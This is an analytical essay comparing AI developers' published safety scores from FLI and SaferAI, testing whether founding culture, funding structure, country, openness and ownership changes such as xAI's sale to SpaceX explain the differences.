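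Both raters score independents higher than divisions among safety-founded companies, and divisions higher than independents among the rest. This may be because a large parent keeps its AI unit's safety practices from being either very weak or very strong. The legal caution that could explain the narrow spread of SaferAI's Big Tech scores would stop the unit from doing almost nothing about safety, while the parent's product plans would stop it from doing as much as founders worried about safety would like.

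If that is right, founding culture should matter less inside a large company, and in these figures it does. Safety-founded independents score 1.89 points higher than other independents on FLI's scale and 21.8 percentage points higher on SaferAI's. Among divisions, the gaps are only 0.91 points and 1 percentage point.

There are, however, very few companies behind any of this. Google DeepMind is the only safety-founded division, so nobody can tell what is typical of such divisions and what is peculiar to Google. The other cells in the table hold two to four companies each. Earlier FLI editions also support only half of the pattern:

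| Edition | Safety-founded: independents | Safety-founded: division | Other: independents | Other: divisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.73 | 1.55 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Summer 2025 | 2.37 | 1.76 | 0.74 | 1.06 |
| Winter 2025 | 2.49 | 2.08 | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Summer 2026 | 2.47 | 2.01 | 0.58 | 1.10 |

The safety-founded independents have led Google DeepMind in every edition, although in December 2024 this was only because of Anthropic, as OpenAI scored below Google DeepMind. Among the other companies, the divisions led only in the two summer editions. The independents in that group include DeepSeek and xAI, whose scores have changed a lot, partly because of noise. The evidence that a parent helps a weak performer is therefore much less reliable than the evidence that it holds back a strong one, and even that comes from a single division.

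### Is the grouping fair?

If three of the nine companies were labeled safety-founded at random, the chance that they would be the top three is 1 in 84, or 1.2%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the calculation assumes that the label was chosen without knowledge of the scores. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already taken the top three places in every edition when this comparison grouped them. Any other trait that only those three share would do as well in the test, and they are also leaders in capability.

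All three histories do predate the first edition, so an outsider could have made the prediction in 2023. FLI has since added DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, none of them safety-founded, and all three have scored poorly. This supports the explanation slightly. The support would be stronger if FLI had also added a safety-founded company and graded it highly. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, is an obvious candidate, but FLI selects companies mainly by how well their released models perform. A safety-founded company that is slow to release models will not appear in the index, however careful it is.

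The exclusion of xAI from the safety-founded group is the easiest part of the grouping to dispute. Its founder had warned about AI for years and brought in a safety adviser, so a strict reader of the definition might well include it. Including it would lower the group's average to 1.90, still 1.13 points above the other five companies' average of 0.77. Only 4 of the 126 possible groups of four would average at least 1.90.

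The reversal is less robust because it depends on how xAI is classified, as does which funding group is ahead. If xAI counts as a safety-founded independent, the safety-founded independents average 1.86, below Google DeepMind's 2.01, and divisions lead in both cultures. If it counts as a safety-founded division, the reversal returns and is wider than before. Independents then lead divisions by 2.47 to 1.33 among the safety-founded companies and trail them by 0.56 to 1.10 among the rest.

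xAI's case is also a warning against treating a founder's worries as a culture. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence in 2026 of a meaningful safety team there. Leaving xAI out because it turned out badly would make the explanation true by definition, since any safety-founded company that scored poorly could lose the label afterwards. It is better to report both versions.

Another difficulty is that the three safety-founded companies are closely related. Altman and Musk started OpenAI with Google's ownership of DeepMind in mind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn put early money into both DeepMind and Anthropic. Hoffman, who offered to pay for DeepMind's exit, was one of OpenAI's first donors and later sat on its board. They are closer to one family observed three times than to three separate trials of what a safety-minded start does. (The family resemblance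 isn't automatic, though. Arthur Mensch worked at DeepMind before he co-founded Mistral.)

The raters have links to the same circle. OpenAI's launch announcement lists Yoshua Bengio, who served on FLI's first panel, as an adviser. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. SaferAI and FLI now grade every company on this kind of document, which the safety-founded companies introduced. A careful company with a different tradition, such as relying on government inspectors, might look worse than it is.

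Shared beliefs are most likely to raise scores in FLI's existential safety domain, because it gives credit for research and planning on the dangers that worried these founders. But the overall gap doesn't depend on that domain. The three safety-founded companies got a D+, a D+ and a D in it, and the other six got an F. Even if the three were at the top of their grade bands and the other six scored zero, the gap in that domain would be about 1.57 points, almost the same as the overall gap. Dropping the domain would therefore leave the overall gap at about 1.56 or widen it. In current harms, where model tests and reported incidents matter more than beliefs, a similar calculation from the grade bands puts the three at least a full point ahead.

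### What causes what

Even a fair grouping would leave open how culture and funding influence each other. The main possibilities fit into a diagram of arrows, where each arrow means "affects":

- Founding culture → funding model. Founders who fear AI may refuse to work for a large company, or may sell to one only on conditions.
- Founding culture → culture today. Early staff hire people like themselves and write the documents that later staff inherit.
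- Funding model → culture today. A parent or a group of investors can change who leads, who gets promoted and who leaves.
- Funding model → safety score. Money pays for testing, and commercial deadlines can cut it short.
- Culture today → safety score. Staff who care about safety do more of the work that raters look for.

OpenAI's history shows several of these causal links. Its founders' aims led them to choose a nonprofit, so culture shaped funding. OpenAI (2019) later explained that it had decided to scale much faster than it first intended and would need to invest billions of dollars. It created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control, in which the first investors could earn up to 100 times their money and the nonprofit would receive anything beyond that. The mission still affected the terms, because investors and employees had to accept that the company's charter came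 first, even at the expense of their own financial stake. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured again and dropped the cap. By then, its need for money had changed much of what the founders set up, though the nonprofit kept control.

To estimate the whole effect of funding, researchers should compare companies with similar founding cultures, because the first two arrows make founding culture a confounder.

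Matching companies on their current culture as well would be a mistake, because it would hide any effect that funding has on scores by changing culture. Suppose two labs start out equally careful and a large company buys one of them. The new owner's priorities drive away half the lab's safety researchers, and the lab's score falls by half a point. Someone who compares it only with independent labs whose safety teams are equally depleted will find no difference in scores and wrongly conclude that the sale was harmless, even though the sale caused the loss of those researchers.

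Matching labs on present culture can also create a false difference. If parent companies tend to erode a careful culture, a division whose staff are now as careful as an independent lab's probably began with more careful staff than the lab did. Any other advantage that remained from that stronger start, such as a better charter, would then make the parent look better than it is.

The rule to adjust for founding culture applies only if the culture came before the funding, as it did at DeepMind, which was independent for four years before its sale. Meta and Alibaba Cloud built their AI units inside existing businesses, so the funding came first and probably helped shape the units' culture, because advertising and shopping companies rarely start AI labs out of concern about safety. The only division in FLI's sample that was founded over safety concerns is one that its parent bought.

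For Meta and Alibaba Cloud, then, founding culture is partly a result of the funding model, so adjusting for it may remove some of the effect of being a division. Comparing only the safety-founded companies avoids this problem, since all three began outside Big Tech, but it leaves just Anthropic and OpenAI to compare with Google DeepMind.

### Culture today

Safety research is the best evidence that founding culture has lasted. OpenAI had only about 100 staff in 2019, but safety was one of its three main areas, alongside capabilities and policy. Safety research is still a main reason FLI's reviewers put the three safety-founded companies ahead of the rest on existential safety. Google DeepMind's research is much stronger than its written commitments. One plausible reason is that a parent company has little objection to its scientists publishing safety papers but a strong interest in what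 its AI unit promises to do.

Staff departures are more ambiguous evidence. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He moved to Anthropic, so his departure weakened OpenAI's culture and presumably strengthened Anthropic's.

Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in 2026 over a military contract. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he says he spent months asking colleagues and respected outsiders to help keep the company's existing commitment against supporting autonomous weapons, and that nearly all of them declined. The commentary *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* treats the contract as what Hassabis had tried to prevent when he sold the company. Turner's account is one man's view of a campaign he lost, but it is on record that a condition of the 2014 sale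 failed. That failure fits the view that a parent company can eventually undo what founders negotiated. It is weaker evidence against labs that are divisions of a larger company in particular, because the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and OpenAI had also gradually abandoned earlier bans on military work.

Counting resignations would be a poor way to rank cultures, because a company that never hired people who care strongly about safety would have no one to leave in protest. The Future of Life Institute also cites Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement and other suppression of dissent, which could keep complaints from reaching outsiders.

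Google DeepMind's independence shrank again in August 2026. Hassabis gave up running the unit to become Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over as a senior vice president who reports to Google's chief executive, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). In Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), three of the lab's engineers said that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, and that the lab was losing some of its independence. One called the change a small step in a continuing trend. Google said Hassabis was moving into an expanded role. This happened after FLI stopped collecting evidence for its Summer 2026 edition, so Google DeepMind's score of 2.01 doesn't reflect it.

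Commercial interest can also keep a safety culture going. According to To Vima, Anthropic's staff know that its brand strategy is to present the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. A company that sells itself this way has a financial reason to keep its safety researchers, and also a reason to look more careful than it is. Outsiders would have trouble telling a lasting founding culture from good marketing, since both produce research papers, detailed policies and long reports on new models.

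The Future of Life Institute (FLI) admits that its method may undervalue safety culture because it focuses on practices it can observe and document. The scores could therefore understate the lead of the safety-founded companies, if their staff are careful in ways that leave no public trace. The scores could also miss a decline, because a company's score would still rise if it published more about safety while the people who cared most about it were leaving. Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company's FLI score rose from 1.32 that December to 2.28 in Summer 2026. Much of the rise came when FLI rebuilt its indicators, and OpenAI may also have improved its testing and policies.

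## What else separates high scorers from low scorers?

Besides having founders who worried about AI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all American-owned, build some of the most capable models, sell access to their best models without letting anyone download them, and answered FLI's latest survey. Any of these other traits could explain their high scores about as well as founding culture does. The averages below are again new calculations from published scores, and xAI counts as an independent lab unless stated otherwise.

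### Answering the survey

The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for Summer 2026 took the top five places. They averaged 1.83, against 0.58 for the four that did not answer. The five that answered in Winter 2025, which included xAI instead of Meta, also took the top five places, averaging 1.87 against 1.03 for the rest. If answering were unrelated to scores, the chance of respondents taking all of the top five places would be 1 in 126 in Summer 2026 and 1 in 56 in Winter 2025.

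Z.ai took fifth place by only 0.01 points over Alibaba Cloud in Summer 2026 and 0.02 over Meta in Winter 2025. The Summer 2026 evidence may also contain a mistake. In its sheet on incidents, FLI credits Alibaba Cloud with emergency drills and a round-the-clock duty roster, citing question 32 of a survey that Alibaba Cloud never returned. These answers could be Z.ai's, since Z.ai's entry has no survey answers and FLI praises its incident response elsewhere. Such a mix-up could easily change a score by more than 0.01 points.

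Answering the survey is itself an information-sharing indicator, but with equal weights it would add at most about 0.07 points to a company's overall score. The answers probably matter more as evidence for other indicators. Google DeepMind's safety framework doesn't mention any protection for staff who report problems, but the company described its whistleblowing policy in the survey, so reviewers could take it into account. Answering doesn't guarantee a good grade, though. Z.ai answered and got an F in governance, lower than the D- Alibaba Cloud got without answering.

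Companies with more to report may also be more willing to complete the Future of Life Institute (FLI) survey. In Winter 2025, FLI listed completing the survey among the improvements at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so presumably neither had done so for the previous edition, in which they still came first and third. Max Tegmark of FLI told Axios that taking part "shows that they care". If so, completing the survey is a sign of care rather than a cause of high scores.

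Half of the independent labs answered, compared with two of the three divisions. If the independents that answered were given two thirds of the weight, as among the divisions, the independents' average would rise from 1.21 to 1.45, just above the divisions' 1.40. This adjustment is fair only if funding doesn't influence whether a company answers, for example through a parent company's press office.

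### Country and regulation

The five American-owned companies average 1.78, and the three Chinese ones average 0.74. A lab's country can affect both its funding and its score, because it determines which investors and stock exchanges the lab can turn to and which laws apply.

The Future of Life Institute's briefing for reviewers sorts Chinese rules into five kinds: national laws, local regulations, voluntary technical standards, drafts and policy guidance. Even the non-binding kinds can influence companies. Regulators use some voluntary standards to judge whether a company has met a binding rule, and companies may follow a draft early to keep officials' goodwill. The briefing's evidence for each domain begins with a summary of the Chinese rules that apply to it.

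The Chinese companies' grades are better where binding rules exist. National rules require them to label AI-generated content and to limit the personal data they collect. Both duties count towards the current harms grade, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a C- and Meta a D-. In its sheet, FLI treats all three Chinese companies as marking AI-written text because the law requires it, but it found no such marking at Anthropic. No binding national rule explicitly covers the most severe risks of advanced models, and all three Chinese companies got an F in risk assessment. A Shenzhen regulation requires advance assessment of high-risk AI, but it doesn't apply in Beijing and Zhejiang, where these companies are based.

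In Summer 2026, reviewers criticized companies that rely entirely on government guidance for existential safety, calling this strategy "complete passivity". In Winter 2025, however, the Future of Life Institute had counted Z.ai's willingness to defer to outside authorities in an emergency as progress. These judgments are compatible because letting officials take charge in an emergency is a useful safeguard, but a company that only follows rules has no plan for dangers the rules don't yet cover.

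It is less clear that deference deserves low marks in the other domains. FLI admits that companies may be no more likely to keep voluntary promises, which are common in America, than to follow draft laws, which are common in China. A Chinese company preparing for an official security assessment may do work that an American company would describe in a published framework, but it would earn less credit because outsiders can't read about it.

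Strict regulation doesn't guarantee a high score either. Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, which FLI calls a leader in AI safety regulation. Scores can also vary widely within one country. American-owned companies scored from 0.65 to 2.66, a spread almost twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages.

### Capability

A company with a stronger model has more dangers to test for, and so more tests to report. For biological and chemical risks, the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 sheet lists nine items for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five each for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It marks DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral "Not Mentioned". Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, but the institute did not count this as risk assessment.

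Worrying results give a company more to write about. Meta found that its Muse Spark model, without safeguards, met its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological dangers, so it had safeguards to describe and a release to justify. A developer whose model is too weak to help with chemical or biological weapons may not need as many tests, so an F in risk assessment doesn't necessarily mean the model is dangerous. But the developer has to run some tests to find out whether it is.

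Capability affects funding too. Investors will put billions of dollars into a lab with leading models, which lets it stay independent. A lab that falls behind may have to sell itself or may lose its staff to a larger company, as Inflection did when most of its employees went to Microsoft. The high-scoring independent labs could therefore partly be the ones whose models were good enough to keep them independent.

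Stelling and colleagues identify Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as the leaders in capability when SaferAI rated safety frameworks in December 2025. These five average 24.8% on SaferAI's scale, and the other seven companies average 15.0%. But a company outside the five scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that other developers may face less pressure to carry out their promises, which makes ambitious promises easier to publish. They also suggest that developers of weaker models may face less pressure to publish detailed plans at all, so capability could either raise or lower framework scores.

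xAI is the main exception to the pattern. Its models are capable enough to put it among the five, but it got a D- for risk assessment from FLI, and one reviewer found "gaping holes" in its testing. Being able to build a strong model evidently doesn't ensure that a company tests it well.

### Open weights and Mistral's reply

Mistral told Axios that FLI's approach penalises companies that release their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Releasing the weights lets anyone download, run and modify the model. Mistral argued that business customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that it is also risky to let a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone.

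DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which release the weights of their flagship models, average 0.56, compared with 1.63 for the other six companies. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) marks open weights down under one indicator, which covers protecting a model's safeguards from later modification, because anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away. In Winter 2025, FLI also urged Meta, which at the time released the weights of its main models, to be more cautious about doing so. Mistral is therefore right that openness lowers a company's score.

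The direct effect is small, however. That indicator is one of nine in its domain, so with equal weights it is worth at most 4.0 ÷ 9 ÷ 6, or about 0.07 points overall. With those extra points, Mistral would still be last at 0.40. Developers can also earn credit for openness under user privacy, because customers who run a model on their own computers don't have to send their data to its developer.

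Mistral also does worse than the other two open developers on all four sets of safety tests that FLI uses:

| Test | Mistral | DeepSeek | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| AIR-Bench (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| TrustLLM (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Center for AI Safety (lower is better) | 69.3 | 60.2 | 54.5 |

AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that it should refuse. Z.ai's model scored highest of the eight that FLI lists, even though Z.ai's customers, like Mistral's, can add their own controls. Customer controls are therefore a weak explanation for why Mistral's models refuse less by default. Open weights don't explain Mistral's place in the bottom group of the Foundation Model Transparency Index either, because Wan and colleagues graded the company on Mistral Medium 3, whose weights it had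 not released.

All three open developers are independent labs, so openness could be hiding an advantage of independence. Among the six companies with closed flagships, the independents lead the divisions by 1.86 to 1.40, or by 2.47 to 1.21 if xAI counts as part of SpaceX. This comparison is nearly the same as the one between American-owned companies, with Alibaba Cloud added. Funding could also cause openness, since a lab without a parent's cloud business or existing users may give its model away to attract customers. In that case, comparing only closed developers would hide a real effect of funding.

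### Legal caution

Stelling and colleagues document that Google DeepMind's safety framework became vaguer in 2025. In version 2.0, the company wrote that its argument for a model's safety "will be updated" through further testing, but in version 3.0 it wrote only that the argument "may be". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Google's lawyers may have influenced these changes, but the published texts don't show who asked for them.

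xAI made similar changes between February and August 2025, when it was still an independent lab. It had promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, and now wrote that it "may notify" them. It also dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. Vague wording is therefore not peculiar to large listed companies.

Other large companies have made fairly firm commitments. Microsoft promises to retest its models at least every six months. Amazon names the senior executives who must receive a report when a model crosses a danger threshold. On rules for deciding whether a model can go ahead, SaferAI gave Meta, Microsoft and Amazon 75% each, the same as Anthropic and OpenAI, while the independents xAI and Cohere got 10%.

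What companies publish about their models gives slightly more support to legal caution as an explanation. Wan and colleagues point out that reporting a model's risks could make lawsuits more likely. Only four of their thirteen companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release: three of the eight independent labs (AI21 Labs, Anthropic and OpenAI) and one of the five large technology companies (IBM). But IBM also has the highest transparency score, so a large company's lawyers can evidently accept a good deal of disclosure.

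If a parent company's lawyers did lower a division's score, that would be part of the funding model's effect, because a division with a parent company also has that company's lawyers.

### Customers

A company that runs a mass consumer chatbot faces risks that a company selling to businesses mostly avoids. Many of the incidents in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 evidence involve consumer products. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they blame on chatbots, and court filings accuse Meta of letting minors use romantic chatbot companions. In the entries for Anthropic and Mistral, by contrast, hackers used Anthropic's coding tool to attack about thirty organisations, and others stole source code from Mistral.

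OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek have mass consumer products, while Anthropic, Z.ai and Mistral sell mainly to businesses. Alibaba Cloud does a good deal of both. The consumer and business groups have similar overall averages, at 1.35 and 1.29. In current harms, using the nominal point value of each letter grade, the business group averages about 1.5 and the consumer group about 1.1. That fits the idea that consumer products create more safety problems, but the business group has only three companies, and Anthropic's B- accounts for its whole lead.

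FLI also records incidents without dividing them by the number of users. Two equally careful companies would have very different records if one had a hundred times as many users as the other. This could count against divisions in particular, because Google and Meta can offer a chatbot to the billions of people who already use their other products.

The Transparency Index shows a much larger difference in openness between companies with different types of customer. Its four companies focused on business customers (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) average about 68 out of 100, and the other nine average about 29. All four prepared their own reports, but so did Google, OpenAI and Meta, which did not reach the top group. The four may still be unusually open for companies of their kind. Cohere, Microsoft and NVIDIA declined to take part, and one company that declined told Wan and colleagues that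 such transparency was not appropriate for companies focused on enterprise customers.

### Nine companies and seven factors

The table lists the companies in order of their Summer 2026 scores. "Capability leader" follows the list by Stelling and colleagues, and "closed flagship" means the company has not released the weights of its best model.

| Company | Score | Funding | Safety-founded | American-owned | Capability leader | Answered survey | Closed flagship | Mass consumer product |
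|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Independent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Independent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Division | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Division | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Independent | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Division | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
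| xAI | 0.65 | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Independent | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Independent | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The columns for American ownership and capability are identical, so these nine scores cannot show how much each contributes to a company's score. Adding a full point for American ownership and nothing for capability would predict the same score for each company as doing the reverse.

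The other columns overlap almost as much. Each company can have up to five "yes" answers in the columns from "safety-founded" to "closed flagship". The top three companies have five, Meta has four, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have one each, and DeepSeek and Mistral have none. Only xAI, with three, is out of order. Adding more factors to a statistical model would not help, because a model with seven effects and a starting level has eight adjustable numbers, which can fit nine scores closely even if none of the factors matters.

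OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the only two companies that match on everything in the table except funding. OpenAI, the independent lab, leads by 0.27 points. It also led in both 2025 editions, by 0.34 and then 0.23, but trailed by 0.23 in December 2024. The two companies differ in many ways the table doesn't cover, including their leaders and research traditions, so the gap can't be attributed to Google's ownership alone.

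## Do grades move when a company's owner or funding changes?

A company that changes owner keeps most of its other traits, so we can learn more by following it over time than by comparing two companies as different as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Three companies in the FLI Index have changed owner or funding since 2025. xAI's score fell by 0.52 points after SpaceX bought it, but some of its worst publicity came before the sale, and DeepSeek's score fell slightly further without a change of owner or funding. The scores of the other two, OpenAI and Z.ai, moved roughly as other companies' did. The comparisons below are new calculations from FLI's published scores.

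### Comparing a company with its earlier self

xAI had the same founder, home country and founding aims the day after its sale as the day before. None of these can explain a change in its score, so a before-and-after comparison removes them as confounders. That is a large gain, because founding culture predicts scores so well.

The comparison still needs a benchmark, since scores also rise and fall for companies to which nothing in particular has happened. The usual method, called difference in differences, subtracts their average change:

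effect of the sale ≈ (change in xAI's score) − (average change at companies whose funding stayed the same)

This works only if xAI would otherwise have moved in step with the others. There are several ways for that to fail:

- Something else may have happened to the company in the same months.
- The sale may be a symptom of trouble. A lab that is running out of money might cut its safety work and look for a buyer at the same time.
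- The company may have changed its behaviour before the deal, in which case the earlier score already includes part of the effect.
- FLI may have changed its indicators in a way that hurts one company more than the rest.

| Company | What changed | Before | After | Change | Unaffected companies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | New legal structure, October 2025 | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 | +0.16 | +0.02 |
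| Z.ai | Hong Kong listing, January 2026 | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| xAI | Purchase by SpaceX, February 2026 | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | −0.10 | −0.42 |

The unaffected companies are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek. The comparisons for Z.ai and xAI also include Alibaba Cloud. The "after" scores are all from Summer 2026. OpenAI's "before" score is from Summer 2025 because FLI stopped collecting evidence for the Winter 2025 edition on November 8, only weeks after the restructuring.

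### xAI and SpaceX

SpaceX confirmed the purchase on February 2, 2026, in an all-stock deal that valued xAI at roughly $250 billion, according to the Future of Life Institute. The evidence for the Summer 2026 score runs to June 3. Of the seven months since the previous edition's cut-off, xAI spent nearly three as an independent lab and four as part of SpaceX. A good deal else happened in that time:

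- In January, users of xAI's Grok chatbot made sexualised images of real people on a huge scale. Researchers counted about 3 million sexualised images in under two weeks, around 23,000 of them showing children. xAI first blamed the users, then announced restrictions on January 15, but people could still make such images in the separate Grok app.
- FLI added two indicators, one for major incidents and one for military use.
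- xAI did not answer FLI's survey, for the first time since the first edition.

The image scandal came before the sale, so SpaceX's ownership cannot have caused it. The scandal's direct effect on the score was also small. It falls under current harms, a domain that also covers the new indicators and can account for at most 0.10 points of xAI's fall. The missing survey would account for about another 0.07. About 0.35 points remain unexplained, although a reviewer appalled by the images may have marked xAI down in other domains too.

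xAI's governance grade fell from D to F and its information-sharing grade from C to D. One of the four governance indicators is the company's legal structure and ownership, and the only new fact that FLI gave reviewers under that heading was the sale itself. (xAI had given up its status as a benefit corporation in 2024, and the Winter 2025 reviewers knew that.) A reviewer who distrusts corporate parents could therefore have lowered the grade without any change in how xAI behaved. This makes the score slightly circular as evidence about funding. The effect is probably small, though. If the indicator counts for a quarter of its domain, a drop from D to F on it lowers the overall score by 1.0 ÷ 24, or 0.04 points.

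The drop in the safety frameworks grade from D+ to D is harder to explain. Reviewers assessed the same document, dated August 20, 2025, both times, so SpaceX cannot have made it worse. The reviewers may have raised their standards as other companies published fuller frameworks, or a slightly different panel may have graded the same text more harshly.

DeepSeek's grade fell by 0.55 points, even though its first outside funding round closed too late to affect the Summer 2026 edition. A drop as large as xAI's can therefore happen without a change of funding. Among xAI and the five unaffected companies, xAI had the second-largest fall. If the sale had made no difference and each of the six companies was equally likely to have any rank, xAI would come first or second a third of the time.

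Even a clear fall in xAI's score would be little evidence about the effect of control by a parent company, because Elon Musk ran both xAI and SpaceX before and after the deal. The sale changed xAI's source of funding much more than it changed who could overrule its engineers. Access to SpaceX's revenue should have eased any pressure to release models early, yet the score fell, which is weak evidence against the idea that a shortage of cash is what lowers safety scores.

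Four months is also a short time for a new owner to change how a lab works. xAI replaced its framework on June 30, after the cut-off. By July the integration extended to branding, and *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, listed Grok 4.5 as a release from SpaceXAI (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The next edition of the index should therefore be a better test, although it won't isolate the effect of the purchase because SpaceX has since sold shares to the public too.

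### OpenAI, Z.ai and the latest deals

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns but left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control. The foundation kept the committee that oversees safety and security. It also received shares that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion and will receive more if the company reaches a valuation milestone, so the body meant to restrain OpenAI gains when the company's valuation rises.

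OpenAI's scores rose over the year, although they should have dropped if unlimited returns make a lab less careful. They went from 2.10 in Summer 2025 to 2.31 in Winter 2025 and 2.28 in Summer 2026. OpenAI's overall gain of 0.18 points was close to the 0.16 gained by the unaffected companies, so the restructuring had no visible effect on its scores.

Reviewers were divided about the new structure. In Winter 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), they criticised it but preferred a public benefit corporation to an ordinary for-profit company. OpenAI's governance grade fell from C+ to C in Summer 2026. FLI had carried over its description of the structure from the previous edition, so the drop more likely reflects other evidence, such as reviewers' complaint that OpenAI's treatment of whistleblowers did not match its policy.

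The date of the restructuring is a poor dividing line, however. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it wanted to free the business from the nonprofit's control, then dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after protests. Managers who expected the profit cap to be removed could have changed their behavior well before October. The Summer 2025 score would then already reflect some of the restructuring's effects, and comparing it with later scores would understate any harm.

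Z.ai's score fell by 0.24 points between the editions before and after it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. That was slightly less than the average fall of 0.33 for the other two Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud (0.11) and DeepSeek (0.55). All three dropped to an F in risk assessment in the same edition, Z.ai from a D+ and the others from a D, which suggests a common cause, such as stricter reviewers. FLI's evidence on company structure describes Z.ai only as a for-profit company and doesn't mention the listing, so reviewers may not have taken it into account.

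SaferAI's ratings provide no evidence on these three cases. SaferAI gave OpenAI 33% both before and after the restructuring, but it scored the same framework both times. Its December 2025 scores came too early to reflect Z.ai's listing or xAI's sale, and it had no framework from Z.ai to score.

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 and DeepSeek's funding round in June should be more informative, because both are large changes at companies with several earlier FLI scores. If pressure from investors lowers scores, both companies' scores should fall relative to the others' over the next few editions.

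### Meta's rise without a new owner

Meta's score doubled from 0.65 (an F) in December 2024 to 1.32 (a D+) in Summer 2026, although its controlling shareholder and its reliance on advertising income did not change. That 0.67-point rise is larger than xAI's fall.

Much of Meta's gain came early and may not reflect anything the company did. Its score rose by 0.41 points between the first two editions, when FLI rebuilt its indicators, and the other five companies in both editions gained 0.30 on average. Meta's latest rise, of 0.22 points, is stronger evidence of a change at the company because every other company's score fell.

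Meta published a good deal in that time:

- Its first safety framework appeared in February 2025, with a revision in July. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.
- A second version, in April 2026, added loss of control over AI systems. It also named the people responsible for release decisions, the chief AI officer and a director of alignment and risk. Winter 2025 reviewers had complained that this was unclear.
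- A safety report on its Muse Spark model described tests by outsiders who had access before release.
- Meta also answered FLI's survey for Summer 2026, including questions about its unpublished whistleblowing policy.

Between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, Meta's grades rose in four domains. Its grade for information sharing improved most, from D- to D+, while its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-. Meta still has no audit of whether it follows its framework, and it does not disclose which test results would count as dangerous for chemical and biological risks.

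Reviewers also noticed a change in Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI after a leadership reshuffle. If that is what raised the score, who runs a division can matter a great deal even when its funding stays the same. This possibility also complicates the case of xAI, whose funding changed under the same leader.

### The retreat from pause pledges

A change that affects several companies at once may not show up in their scores. For example, FLI's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had retreated from unilateral pause pledges. Axios took this as a sign that the industry's voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

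Anthropic's change is the best documented. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level required. If a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause. Version 3.0, which Anthropic released on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. GovAI, a research nonprofit in London, describes two reasons that Anthropic gave:

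- Catastrophic risk depends on what every leading developer does. If Anthropic paused and others carried on, it would fall behind, lose its ability to do useful safety research and leave the lead to less careful companies.
- The old rules rewarded self-deception. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would bring expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it.

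Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do. It moved many tougher safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. For example, it will try to promote protection strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model, but it no longer promises to put that protection in place alone. In exchange, it committed to publishing a list of safety goals, which it describes as non-binding, and a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. It also promised to match a competitor's safeguards where they are more effective and cost about the same.

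GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund were at first rather negative about the update. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more transparent. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They also argued that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

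They became more positive on a closer reading, particularly because they thought the risk reports and the list of goals would make Anthropic more transparent. They were also less worried than others about the lost pledge, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely and partly because the old policy contained an escape clause. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. They preferred an open admission to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. FLI's panel, by contrast, urged Anthropic to reverse the change.

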